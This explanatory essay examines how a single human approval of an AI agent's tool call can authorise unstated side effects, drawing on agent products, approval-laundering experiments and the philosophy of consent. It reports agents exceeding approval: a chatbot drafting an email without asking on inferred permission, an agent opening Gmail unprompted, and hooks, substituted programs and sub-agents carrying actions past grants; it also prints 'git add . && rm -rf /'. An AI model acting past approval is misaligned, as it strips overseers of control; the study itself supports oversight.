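# Bundled Side Effects in Human Approval of AI Agent Actions

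## What does a person authorise when they approve an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell that runs commands, an email account or a payment service. Its actions change files, websites and other people's inboxes, so most products have a person review an action before the agent takes it. The agent pauses, and the person sees a description of the planned action and allows or refuses it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this arrangement in 15 of the 21 production agents they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

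When a person answers yes to a short approval question, the agent carries out an action that may do several things at once, including some not mentioned in the question. These unmentioned effects are bundled side effects.

### One approval, step by step

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, reduces the approval process to four steps: the model proposes an action, the harness checks it, a human approves it, and a tool executes it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the model's requests and determines when to ask a person for approval. Anthropic documents all four steps in detail for Claude Code, its coding agent.

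A language model cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's developer page *Bash tool* explains that the model replies with a structured block that names a command, and the developer's application runs the command and returns the output. The block is a tool call, a single request to run a tool with given arguments. Approval comes after the model names the command and before the application runs it.

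Next the harness checks the call against its rules, which settle many calls at this stage. According to Anthropic, the harness first runs hooks, which are small programs that inspect each call. It then checks deny rules, ask rules, the session's general permission mode, and allow rules, in that order. The harness sends a call out for a decision if an ask rule matches it or if none of the other checks settles it. Reading a file inside the working folder is normally allowed without a prompt. The harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Anthropic explains that instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but don't change what the harness permits.

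Users can easily misjudge when an agent will ask for approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. One of them, the Claude chatbot, sometimes acted without asking even when set to "Needs approval", in one case creating an email draft.

When the harness does ask, the person sees an approval prompt. One from Claude Code, shown in Anthropic's documentation, has the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite" and the command itself, `npm test`. It offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the person; and no. The second answer is a standing grant, an approval that also covers future actions, and Claude Code saves it for later sessions in the same project. By contrast, Wang, Li and Tian found that ChatGPT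 Actions and, by default, the agent Manus ask for permission with almost no context.

After a person approves a call, the harness runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which generates the next action. Wang objects that the harness does not verify, before running the call, that its effects will stay within what the approval covered.

Published guidance focuses on the moment before approval. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show a tool call's inputs before running it and always let a person deny the call. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* advises developers to show users "exactly what the action will do, including all arguments". This advice conflates a call's arguments with the results of running it, which can be very different.

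### Request, prompt, call and effects

If the user in the earlier `npm test` example had originally typed "fix the login bug", that would be the request. The prompt's wording is "Run the test suite", and the call's argument is `npm test`. The effects depend on what the project's configuration file lists under "test", which could be forty harmless checks, or those checks and a script that wipes a local database.

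Any of these can differ from the others. An agent that responds to the login bug by upgrading three unrelated libraries has gone beyond the request, which is overreach, even if it describes the upgrade accurately. The description can also fail to match the command. Wang treats this mismatch as a separate problem, because a person can misunderstand what they are approving even when the action does exactly what the command permits.

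The link between a call and its effects is the hardest to inspect. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. These are standard commands, but what they do depends on a project file called the Makefile. The cleaning step deletes the build folder in one project, but the source code and the repository's history in another. The command is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the command cannot tell which will be deleted, however carefully they read it.

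A file edit call, by contrast, contains the new text, so showing its arguments shows the change. Wang, Li and Tian observe that products tend to display file edits as a before-and-after comparison, whereas prompts for shell commands, which are much more common, show a single raw line. People therefore get less help with shell commands, even though the text of a command reveals less about its effects.

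An *effect* is a change or disclosure that an action causes. Disclosure is included because a script can read a password and send it away without altering anything on the machine. A *named effect* is one stated in the approval prompt. A *side effect* is an effect of the approved action that is not stated in the prompt. It may be routine or welcome, or even what the user mainly wanted. A *bundled approval* is a single approval that authorises two or more consequential effects, stated or not.

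The word "consequential" is necessary because without it every approval would count as a bundle. When Wu and colleagues recorded everything that one dependency-checking script did, the raw trace was 165 kilobytes. They cut it to 3.4 kilobytes by keeping effects such as lasting file changes, attempts to reach the network, visible output and reads of protected files. Approvers would not want to be asked about the rest. Which effects count as consequential is partly a matter of judgement, and depends on whose files and network are involved.

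### "Publish version 2.4?"

In a constructed example, a small company maintains a software package and a website that runs on it. A developer has spent the afternoon working with an agent on the next version and types "let's get 2.4 out". The agent prepares a tool call that runs the project's release script. The developer sees the prompt "Publish version 2.4?" with yes and no buttons. If she clicks yes, the script does four things.

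| Effect | Can the company undo it? | Whom does it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits every edited file to the project's history | Yes, while the commit stays on the company's own machines | Colleagues who share the project |
| Uploads the package to a public registry | In part: it can withdraw the version, but not the copies people have downloaded | Anyone who uses the registry |
| Deploys the new version to the live site | Mostly: it can restore the old version, though visitors will have used the new one meanwhile | Every visitor |
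| Emails 1,200 customers | No | 1,200 people |

Readers may disagree about which of these changes the prompt named. To a developer, "publish" most naturally means the upload to the registry, which makes the other three side effects. A colleague in marketing might take it to mean the change to the website. Prompts in everyday language are often ambiguous in this way because they describe a purpose and leave the reader to work out the changes.

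The table also shows why some effects are much more serious than others. Software can restore a project from a snapshot, but Wu and colleagues point out that this cannot undo effects beyond the machine. The developer also cannot safely judge the four effects one at a time. Suppose one of the edited files is a scratch note with a database password in it. The commit alone would be a nuisance that she could clean up. But if the upload then sends the same file to a public registry, strangers have the password, and restoring the project does not undo the disclosure.

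Some vocabulary for these differences already exists. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes on its blog four labels that suppliers can attach to their tools, for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to call twice, and whether it reaches outside parties. The labels fit the mass email badly, because sending it adds messages and deletes nothing, so it is not destructive in the protocol's sense. No label covers whether an action can be taken back, which is probably what the developer would most want to know. Each set of labels also describes a whole tool, so a single release tool would carry one set for all four effects. The project stresses that the labels are only hints, which an untrustworthy supplier can falsify. As of March 2026, no application that used the protocol displayed them in its approval prompts.

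### Open and hidden bundles

If the prompt instead listed all four effects, including the number of customers, above the same two buttons, it would be an open bundle, in which the prompt shows every consequential effect but takes a single answer for all of them. The original prompt was a hidden bundle because it left out at least one consequential effect. A prompt that mentioned the registry and the website but not the email would still be a hidden bundle.

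The developer is much better off with the open version, since she now knows about the email. But if she wants the release without the email, she has no button for that and must either approve both or hold back both.

Current products give the developer few options between approving and refusing the whole action. Wang, Li and Tian found that the most common choice in production is allow or deny, plus an option to remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the person edit the call's arguments before approving. That would help her only if the release script accepted an argument such as "skip the email".

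Claude Code lets people attach a comment when they approve or refuse an action, but the comment can't limit what they approve. According to Anthropic, a comment attached to a refusal reaches the model as the reason for it, and the agent carries on from there, perhaps with a narrower proposal. A comment attached to an approval reaches the model after the action has run. If someone answers "yes, but hold the email" to an action that includes emailing 1,200 customers, the email goes out before the agent reads the comment. To approve only part of the bundle, they have to refuse all of it, explain why, and wait for a narrower proposal.

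### No attacker required

An approved action can usually carry hidden side effects without anyone intending to deceive the approver. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe approvals that identify a command exactly but omit effects of the workflow it starts. They trace these omissions to the normal behaviour of developer tools, such as a package installation that also runs the project's own follow-up script. Wang likewise assumes an honest model and no planted instructions, and gives the example of an approved `git commit` in a project whose settings add further files to every commit.

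The release script could easily have such a history. Perhaps a colleague added the email step last spring because customers kept complaining that nobody told them about new versions. The agent may never have opened the script. If so, its question would be sincere, but the developer still wouldn't learn from it that the script sends emails.

Zhang and colleagues concede that the same thing happens when a person types the command directly. The mechanism is as old as scripts, but the person is in a different position when an agent makes the call. Someone who types a release command chose it and often knows something about what it does, whereas someone who approves an agent's call did not choose it and sees it only briefly. It may be one of the dozens of prompts that Wang, Li and Tian say a single coding task can produce, in a product whose users approve 93% of such requests, according to an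 Anthropic figure that Wu and colleagues cite. Zhang and colleagues also show that an attacker who can alter the script beforehand can exploit this, but the prompt omits the email even when there is no attacker.

In practice, her approval released the call and everything that followed from it. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents in which Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found the same gap between the authorisation a user selects and the broader one that takes effect. It is harder to say whether she gave permission for the broader one, and researchers who try to measure the problem have had to stipulate an answer. Under Wang's rule, an approval covers what its text names and what the literal command directly produces, but not certain resources that the action reaches only through a mechanism the text never mentions. He presents this as a policy he adopted for his tests, not as a finding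 about what anyone believed they were approving.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat an omitted effect as a gap in the record. They count it as a failure of authorisation only if a policy fixed in advance would have required a different decision had the effect been visible. They also sort effects into six broad classes. An upload and a mass email both belong to the "network" class, so a record that declared the upload as a network effect would also cover the email. They acknowledge that their classes don't capture an effect's destination or severity. This simplification is reasonable for measuring how often records are incomplete, but it would not satisfy the developer, who cares a good deal whether an effect reaches a registry or her customers.

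Her own position depends on whether she had the facts when she answered and whether she could refuse one part without refusing the whole. With "Publish version 2.4?" she had neither the facts nor that choice. Listing the four effects above the same two buttons would give her the facts, but she would still have to approve or refuse everything together.

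## How do several effects end up behind one click?

The release script puts four effects behind one click because people wrote four steps into one file. An agent can also bundle effects without an existing script, by joining several commands on one line, writing a program that calls a dozen tools, or asking for approval of a whole plan. A product can leave details off the approval prompt, or keep applying an answer long after the person has forgotten giving it. All of this happens in ordinary work, though someone who wants to deceive an approver can exploit any of it.

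### Several commands on one line

A shell lets people join commands with symbols such as `&&`, which runs the second command if the first succeeds. An agent can put `git add . && rm -rf /` into a single tool call. The first half prepares edited files for a commit, and the second tries to delete everything on the machine. If a harness compared only the start of the line with its rules, a user who had allowed `git add` would have allowed the deletion too.

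That line is the worked example in OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex. Codex splits the line into two commands, checks each and applies the stricter result, so the deletion stops the whole line from running automatically. According to Anthropic, Claude Code similarly recognises seven separators and runs a joined line without asking only if every part qualifies. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar default for agents in the code editor VS Code.

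Splitting only works if the software can parse the line. If a line contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection to a file, Codex treats the whole line as one invocation, so a rule for `git add` no longer matches. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Microsoft calls its automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and warns that its parsers may miss some commands in a line.

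These checks determine whether the harness prompts for approval, but they don't give the person more ways to answer. In Claude Code, a joined line that needs approval still gets one prompt, and one yes runs the whole line. Answering "don't ask again" can save up to five separate rules at once. Splitting also applies only to the text of the command line. All of these products treat the developer's release script as one command because its four steps are inside the script file.

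### Programs that call the tools

Some agents write a short program that calls the tools, instead of requesting each tool in turn. For the release, an agent might write twenty lines that fetch the customer list, draft a message and send it to each address. Cloudflare and Gumloop, an agent-building platform for businesses, both support this, but they pause for approval at different points.

With Cloudflare's Code Mode, the agent's developer marks individual methods as needing approval. When the program reaches a marked method, the runtime records the method and its arguments, then waits. If the person approves, the runtime reruns the program from the start, using logged results for calls that already finished, then makes the approved call and continues. The person approves one actual call with its actual arguments. Unmarked methods run without approval, and in Cloudflare's own example the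 only marked method is the one that creates a GitHub issue.

Gumloop asks for approval before the program starts. Gumloop's *Human in the loop* explains that the approval card previews the code and lists the tool calls inside it, such as sending an email. One approval covers all of these calls. If the list is complete, this is an open bundle, but the list can't include values the program looks up while running, such as the 1,200 addresses.

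Neither design suits the mass email well. Gumloop's card could show that the program sends email, but not to whom. Under Cloudflare's design, a marked email method inside a loop would presumably stop the program 1,200 times, and a developer who noticed that would soon remove the mark or write one method that sends to the whole list. That method would bundle the emails again, though its arguments could include the list.

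### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source until the person approves. Anthropic lists three possible answers: approve the plan and use auto mode, approve it but review each edit by hand, or keep planning. Choosing auto mode accepts the plan and also passes later decisions in the session from the person to a classifier. If auto mode isn't available, the option becomes "auto-accept edits", which lets the agent delete, move and overwrite files in the working folder without asking, except in some protected locations.

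Suppose the plan includes the line "tidy up the build folder". When the person approves it, the agent hasn't yet chosen a command, so there are no arguments or effects to show. A prompt for a single call omits effects because nobody looked them up, whereas a plan omits some because they depend on choices the agent will make later. A plan does show the person more clearly what the actions are for. The developer might well have noticed "tell customers about the release" as step four and removed it.

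Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably part of the reason, but users also choose "no, keep planning" to ask for a simpler design or a different file name, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with risk.

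### Details missing from the prompt

Even when a call does only one thing, the approval prompt may omit part of what the call contains. Gumloop states that its approval cards show "key details, not every tool argument", and that the viewer's own permissions may hide some of those details. It advises people to review the context of the task as well as the card. The email card pictured in its documentation has fields for the recipient, subject and body. Gumloop's example of a custom approval rule also checks CC and BCC recipients, so the email tool must accept them too. If a card omitted a BCC recipient, the person would approve sending the email to someone whose name they never saw.

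Glean makes a workplace search and agent product. Its *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* describes a panel that shows the target application, the specific record if known, and a short description of the planned change. For some actions, clicking "Allow" opens a preview where the person can edit the content before the agent saves it, which is better than only being able to approve or reject the action. But Google and Microsoft actions that create emails, documents or spreadsheets have no such preview, so "Allow" runs them directly.

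Glean also presents each write separately. In its example, an agent drafts a status update in a Google document and then posts the link in Jira, a tool for tracking work. The person approves the document, the agent gets its link, and the person then approves the Jira comment. They can accept one and skip the other, a choice the developer didn't have. The approvals partly have to come in this order, since the link doesn't exist until the agent has created the document.

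This protection covers interactive sessions in Glean's web application, but not "plan and execute" steps. Scheduled agents can run a small set of writes with no panel, and Glean left the behaviour in Slack and Microsoft Teams unchanged. Whoever builds an agent can also set a step to run without confirmation, so the person using it may never learn that there was something to confirm. Where Glean does ask, it asks once per action, however many effects the action has. If the release consisted of four Glean actions, the developer would get four questions and could refuse the email, but if one action started the release script on another machine, she would get a single question for the whole release.

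Codex relies on a tool's supplier for some decisions about when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can ask about calls to connected applications if the tool advertises side effects, and that it always asks if the tool carries a "destructive" label. If the supplier forgets the label, Codex may not ask at all.

### Programs that the approved program starts

Side effects are hardest to see when an approved command sets off another program. Git, the software that records a project's history, lets a project install hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as just before a commit. They are separate from the hooks in Claude Code that inspect tool calls. Wang built an experiment around a git hook.

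Wang set up a project with two files, a source file and some scratch notes, and left an edit in the notes that nobody had selected for the next commit. Git would normally leave that edit out, but the project's hook ran `git add -A`, which selects every change in the project, before each commit. Wang allowed the agent only one command, `git commit -m "wip"`, gave it a harmless task with no attacker involved, and ran it 20 times. The edit to the notes ended up in the commit in nine runs, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66%.

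In ten of the other eleven runs, the agent tried to commit less than Wang had allowed, such as only the source file, and the harness blocked it because the text didn't match the approved command. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. So a commit went through nine times, and all nine contained the notes. The 45% is the share of runs in which the agent used the approved wording.

Wang states the failure formally. Let G be the grant, meaning the approval or saved rule, and let c be the call that the harness runs. Let σ (sigma) be the state of the environment at that moment, including its hooks and settings. E(c, σ) is the set of everything the call does in that environment, including what any program it starts does. Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the text of the grant permits for that call. The hook runs count as failures because

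`E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c)`

In that environment, the call has at least one effect that the grant's text does not permit. Here, "adds the scratch notes to the commit" is in E but not in Perm_G. Without the hook in σ, the same call would pass the test.

Wang's full definition includes a second kind of failure. He writes D_G(c) for the condition that the call falls under the grant at all, and the harness fails if it runs a call for which D_G(c) is false without getting a new approval. For example, the call might come from a different agent than the one the person approved. A harness can detect this by comparing recorded details, but it can't detect the hook that way because the hook changes nothing in the record of the call. This is why a signed approval token that Wang also tested stopped calls outside the grant but not the failure involving the hook.

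He measured six classes of failure, one of them in two versions.

| Class in Wang's study | What went beyond the approval | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a program that read a file the grant doesn't mention | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Argument | A hook added the scratch notes to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Tool, same name | The approved command name led to a different program, which changed another file | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
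| Tool, different tool | The agent tried to reach the network through the shell, with approval only for a web-fetching tool | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
| Delegation | A second agent used an approval given to the main one | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Temporal | The agent used a rule that stood for an approval from an earlier session | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Semantic | The description of the command didn't name the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

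The zero is a success for the harness, because Claude Code blocked the shell command every time, whatever the web tool was allowed to do. The same-name case is the most unsettling. The approved command was `cat`, which displays a file, but Wang had made that name run a program that also wrote to a second file. In one run the model declined to use a read permission to write, on the grounds that this would be a kind of backdoor, but the substituted program had already changed the second file.

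Some of the perfect scores are less alarming than they look. The scope result treats a file as off limits because the approved text, `npm run test`, doesn't mention it, even though the project's own configuration makes the test command read it. Many developers would consider reading that file part of running the tests, and it counts as a failure only under the policy Wang adopted for his tests. The semantic score has the opposite weakness. It checks only whether a description contains the file's name, so it can miss a description that names the file but still misleads.

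The rates also don't measure how often this happens in practice. Wang planted the hook and the substituted program himself, and tested one harness with one model. He wrote the permissions into a settings file before each run, so no person clicked anything. The temporal runs imitate a rule from an earlier session rather than follow a real approval across sessions. All 138 valid runs also started with extra plugins and a summary of an earlier session in the model's context, so they weren't cleanly independent. He tried to repeat the work on Codex but found no approval step to measure in the mode that scripts can drive. The runs still show that once the hook is there, the approved command commits the extra file.

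Anthropic says Claude Code asks for approval when a command changes to a different folder and then runs git there, even if both parts are read-only, because git can run that folder's hooks. This precaution doesn't cover hooks in the folder where the agent is already working. Anthropic also warns that rules blocking access to a file don't stop a Python script from opening it directly. For users who need to block such scripts too, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts what every process can access.

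### Answers that last

In the cases so far, one click approves a single action, however many effects that action has. A standing grant also approves every later action that fits the same description, and products differ in how broad that description is.

Claude Code keeps a shell rule for later sessions, but permission to edit files ends with the session. VS Code lets the user approve either the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`, which also covers any arguments that follow. Codex may suggest a prefix itself, and OpenAI tells users to review it carefully before accepting. In GitHub's command-line agent, "don't ask again in this repo" applies to one project, but a permanent approval for a web address covers its whole domain in every session, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. Gumloop's tick box covers a whole tool, and users currently can't turn the questions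 back on for the tool that manages files the agent has produced.

Anthropic states that Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. However, the prompt can show only which commands the rule covers, not all the effects of running them. Suppose the developer had saved a rule for the release script a year ago, before her colleague added the email step. The command hasn't changed, so the rule still matches, and the next release emails 1,200 people without a prompt.

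Some rules are broad even as written. Development tools such as `devbox run` execute whatever command follows them, so a rule that allows `devbox run` with anything after it also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the folder. A rule that allows any Python or Node code is broader still, because Python and Node are interpreters, programs that run other programs. It lets the agent do nearly anything the user could do.

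Such rules are common. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allows some shell commands, as of June. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice", but it is unclear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of users with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything; otherwise about half did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Either way, many users have approved an open-ended set of future effects, and the share with hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

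Many users also grant permissions less deliberately. Anthropic found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. It published these figures, along with an experiment on how well testers catch dangerous commands, to argue for replacing most prompts with auto mode. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its figures come from its users' settings, which are better evidence than a survey would be.

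In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside standing rules that would allow arbitrary code and sends those commands to the classifier, but it still applies narrower rules first. The developer's year-old rule for one release script would presumably stay in force. Most users now start in auto mode, because Anthropic has made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. If they never open the settings, a model decides most routine approvals for them, though they see a notice the first time and never have to click on anything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would seem to include a release to a live site.

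A user who has gone back to manual prompts can also end up in auto mode while answering an unrelated question. On the `npm test` prompt, choosing "yes, and switch to auto mode" approves one test run and changes how the harness treats everything after it. Both effects appear in the label, so this is an open bundle, but the second effect is much larger than the first.

### Approvals that pass to other agents and later sessions

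Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which they start and instruct. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sub-agents in Claude Code inherit the permissions of the main conversation. If the main agent is in auto mode, accepts edits automatically or skips prompts, every sub-agent does the same, and developers can't override this for individual sub-agents. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may have different instructions and "less constrained behavior" than the main agent.

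In Wang's delegation test, he allowed the main agent to run one script and gave the sub-agent no permission of its own, but the sub-agent ran the script in 18 of 19 runs. He counts that as a failure because his policy ties an approval to the agent that was present when the person gave it, though he concedes that nothing in Claude Code's approval screen requires that interpretation. Anthropic documents that sub-agents inherit permissions, so the harness worked as its maker intended. It remains unclear whether people who click yes know that their approval also covers agents that don't exist yet.

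Gumloop handles the same situation by asking again. When a sub-agent needs approval, the main conversation shows one card for each pending action, and only the assigned approver can answer. Each action can then be approved or rejected separately, but the approver has more questions to answer, unless someone has already ticked "don't ask again".

An approval can also cover extra actions by lasting longer than the user expects. VS Code offers grants for "this session", which a user might expect to end when the window closes, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that such a grant can remain effective when the user resumes the session. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the application to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without that permission,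 but old ones stayed in the history and kept it if the user went back to them. GitHub's agent, by contrast, has a command that clears both the current session's grants and those saved for the current project.

The researchers tested the other four agents, mostly in May and June 2026, and found other settings that covered more than they seemed to. Codex's automatic reviewer was off by default and easy to turn off again, but when on it applied to every tool in the session, so a user who wanted it for file edits also got it for everything else. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting could hide an automatic reviewer. The browser's log marked the email draft mentioned earlier as requiring no approval, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times. When they asked the chatbot why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. Users could turn this behaviour off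 only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

ChatGPT's two modes were at opposite extremes. In ordinary chat mode, it asked about every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings or prompts, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so. The user's initial request was the only approval they gave in agent mode, and it covered whatever the agent did next.

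## Does consent to an action extend to everything it brings about?

The developer's click on "Publish version 2.4?" sent an email to 1,200 customers, but she may not have consented to the email. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in medicine, where a patient signs a form and a surgeon then does many things the form doesn't mention.

### Consenting to A but not to B

Onora O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, classifies consent as a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping. A person consents to a proposition, which is a particular description of what someone is going to do. These attitudes are opaque, meaning that a person can hold one towards a description without holding it towards everything that follows from it. A woman can believe that her new neighbour called this morning without believing that a convicted burglar called, even if the neighbour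 is one.

Consent to an action therefore doesn't automatically extend to its logical implications, causal consequences or more specific aspects. In O'Neill's example, a patient agrees to a diagnostic genetic test without being told what a positive result would imply. The patient has consented to the test but not to receiving the bad news.

In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill applies the argument to a scandal at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had consented to the removal of tissue, and objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill writes that "as a point of logic the parents were right," even though the hospital's defenders could say that the consent covered organs because organs are made of tissue. Removing an organ is one way of removing tissue, and agreeing to a general description of an action doesn't mean agreeing to every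 way of carrying it out.

One objection to limiting consent to the described action is that nobody can consent to every consequence separately. A surgeon who removes an appendix also leaves a scar, uses gauze and occupies an operating theatre for an hour, and no patient signs for each of these. If consent covered only what was described, almost every operation would include things done without consent.

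Defenders of this reply often add that the patient gave implied consent to the rest. O'Neill objects that this could turn everything a person doesn't protest into something she agreed to. People stay silent because they haven't noticed, because they are tired, or because they fear the consequences of objecting.

She accepts the other half of the reply, that complete consent is impossible because descriptions can always be made longer. But she denies that only consent can justify an action, which removes most of the objection's force. The surgeon may use the gauze because it harms nobody and the operation requires it, whether or not the patient thought about gauze. The reply shows that consent can't be what makes every effect acceptable. It doesn't show that the patient consented to every effect, or settle which effects need her consent.

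### What fixes the scope of consent

An English court faced that problem in the 1890s. According to *Patients' Consent to Operations* (1896), a surgeon named Cullingworth removed both of a patient's ovaries, although he had recognised only one as diseased beforehand. She sued him for operating without her consent. He argued that she had left the operation in his hands and that what he did was necessary, and he won. A main point in dispute was whether she had expressly forbidden the second removal. Asking that question puts the burden on the patient to rule things out in advance. On O'Neill's account, a patient's failure to forbid something is no evidence that she agreed to it.

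In *The Scope of Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021) uses "the scope of consent" to mean the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a woman who lets a friend stay in her summer home while she is away. The question is whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog.

One answer is that it depends on what the owner intended to permit. This gives her a lot of control, but the friend may not know what she intended. A variant adds that she must also communicate the permission, so the dog may come only if she intends to allow it and the friend understands that she does. Philosophers disagree about whether communication matters. Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, a reply to Dougherty, that consent is an attitude and can change what others may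 do even if nobody hears of it.

Dougherty's book rejects the idea that the scope of consent depends on intention. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. She never intended to permit a Labrador, and may have privately wanted to keep Labradors out, but her invitation still seems to cover the dog. This counts somewhat against O'Neill's view. Even if the owner's attitude is opaque, the permission she gave in public can cover more than that attitude does.

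On Dougherty's account, too, the scope of consent depends on more than the words used. An action falls within the scope of someone's consent if she has given consent and not withdrawn it, and if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant it to cover that action. The evidence must support this interpretation both as it stands and when combined with whatever the other party had a duty to find out. Conventions, past dealings and the person's known preferences all count as evidence. How much evidence is sufficient depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

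There is little evidence that the developer meant her approval of the release to include the email. She typed "let's get 2.4 out", and the prompt used the word "publish". If she had run the script several times since her colleague added the email step, and had seen the emails go out, the evidence would be much stronger. An email to 1,200 people can't be recalled, and reading the script or asking her would have taken a minute. By Dougherty's standard, the email was probably outside her consent. The Alder Hey parents' claim would probably succeed by the same standard, since the hospital could easily have asked them about organs.

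In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, Ichikawa (2022) objects that Dougherty confuses what a person consented to with how carefully others must check. He uses Dougherty's example of a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English, leaving the doctor unsure whether the patient means to permit a biopsy. The doctor might then look into how the patient speaks and how well he knows medical terms, and conclude that the patient did understand. On Dougherty's principle, the biopsy would be outside the patient's consent before this inquiry and inside it afterwards, although the patient did nothing in between.

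Ichikawa rightly finds this strange. He prefers to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure. A doctor who skipped the check would have treated the patient carelessly but not assaulted him. Likewise, if the developer did secretly mean the email to go out, Ichikawa would call running the script without checking reckless rather than unauthorised. The two philosophers classify the wrong differently, but both would have wanted someone to check before the email went out.

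Woodard's complaint is more practical. To apply Dougherty's principle, people must decide which evidence both sides should reasonably accept, what was at stake and how much inquiry was due, but these are what they disagree about in disputes over consent. This seems right, and it is a good reason to state important effects before the person answers. Adding "and email 1,200 customers" to the request is much easier than working out afterwards what "publish" meant to her.

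### Why more detail is not always better

Even if consent attaches to descriptions, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* that longer descriptions are the wrong remedy, because consent can't be fully specific and more specific consent isn't always ethically better. They treat consent as a way of waiving particular rights and obligations. A surgeon normally has a duty not to cut people open, and the patient waives that duty for one operation. To do that, she needs to know which protection she is giving up and for what, but she doesn't need to know everything about the operation.

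O'Neill had already described how too much technical detail in consent forms exhausts even the most energetic reader. Hospitals like long forms because the forms protect them against lawsuits, but patients and staff can come to see consent as ticking boxes. She would give people a limited amount of accurate information and make it easy to get more or to withdraw consent. Being able to ask for more lets a patient check that nobody is deceiving her, and being able to withdraw lets her check that nobody is coercing her.

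The second safeguard doesn't cover irreversible actions, as O'Neill acknowledges: "I cannot have my appendix put back in once removed." The person's only protection then is what she learns beforehand. O'Neill also thinks that consent procedures should vary with risk, with less explanation for a blood sample than for surgery. By that reasoning, a prompt can include little detail about a commit that stays on the company's own machines, but should mention the mass email up front.

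*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts that O'Neill has found a serious problem but considers her solution inadequate. Treating deception and coercion as the only concerns raises at least one difficulty. If the agent's question was sincere, nobody deceived or coerced the developer, yet she still didn't know about the email. O'Neill could answer that the prompt offered no second layer of information, so the developer had no way to check. That answer works only if people know when they should look further, and a short, familiar question gives them little reason to.

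### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Biobanks have had to turn this argument into procedures. A biobank stores tissue samples and health data that many researchers use for years, so when a donor signs the consent form, nobody can describe the studies that will follow. Bioethicists have proposed several consent models that differ in how much the donor decides and when.

| Model | What the donor agrees to | Who decides about a new study |
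|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Any future research, without restriction | Nobody asks the donor again |
| Broad | A wide range of future studies that nobody can yet specify | An ethics committee checks that the study fits |
| Tiered | Categories the donor picks, such as cancer research only | The donor's original choices decide, though some schemes ask again |
| Dynamic | Whatever the donor chooses as information about studies arrives | The donor, through an online system |
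| Specific | One described study | The donor, each time |

Broad consent is much like the standing permissions that coding agents offer, except that an ethics committee checks that later uses stay within the biobank's purpose. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* uses this check to distinguish broad consent from blanket consent. A saved rule that lets an agent run a release script has no such check, so by this classification it is closer to blanket consent for that one command.

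Each step towards finer control takes someone more time. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* notes that under tiered consent, researchers must keep track of different permissions for different donors, and donors must study all the options at the start. Dynamic consent spreads that work over the years. Its supporters believe it improves recruitment and trust, but donors may have to read another message for each new study. One variant reduces the messages by letting donors set rules in advance for which studies to approve or reject, which brings back a kind of standing permission.

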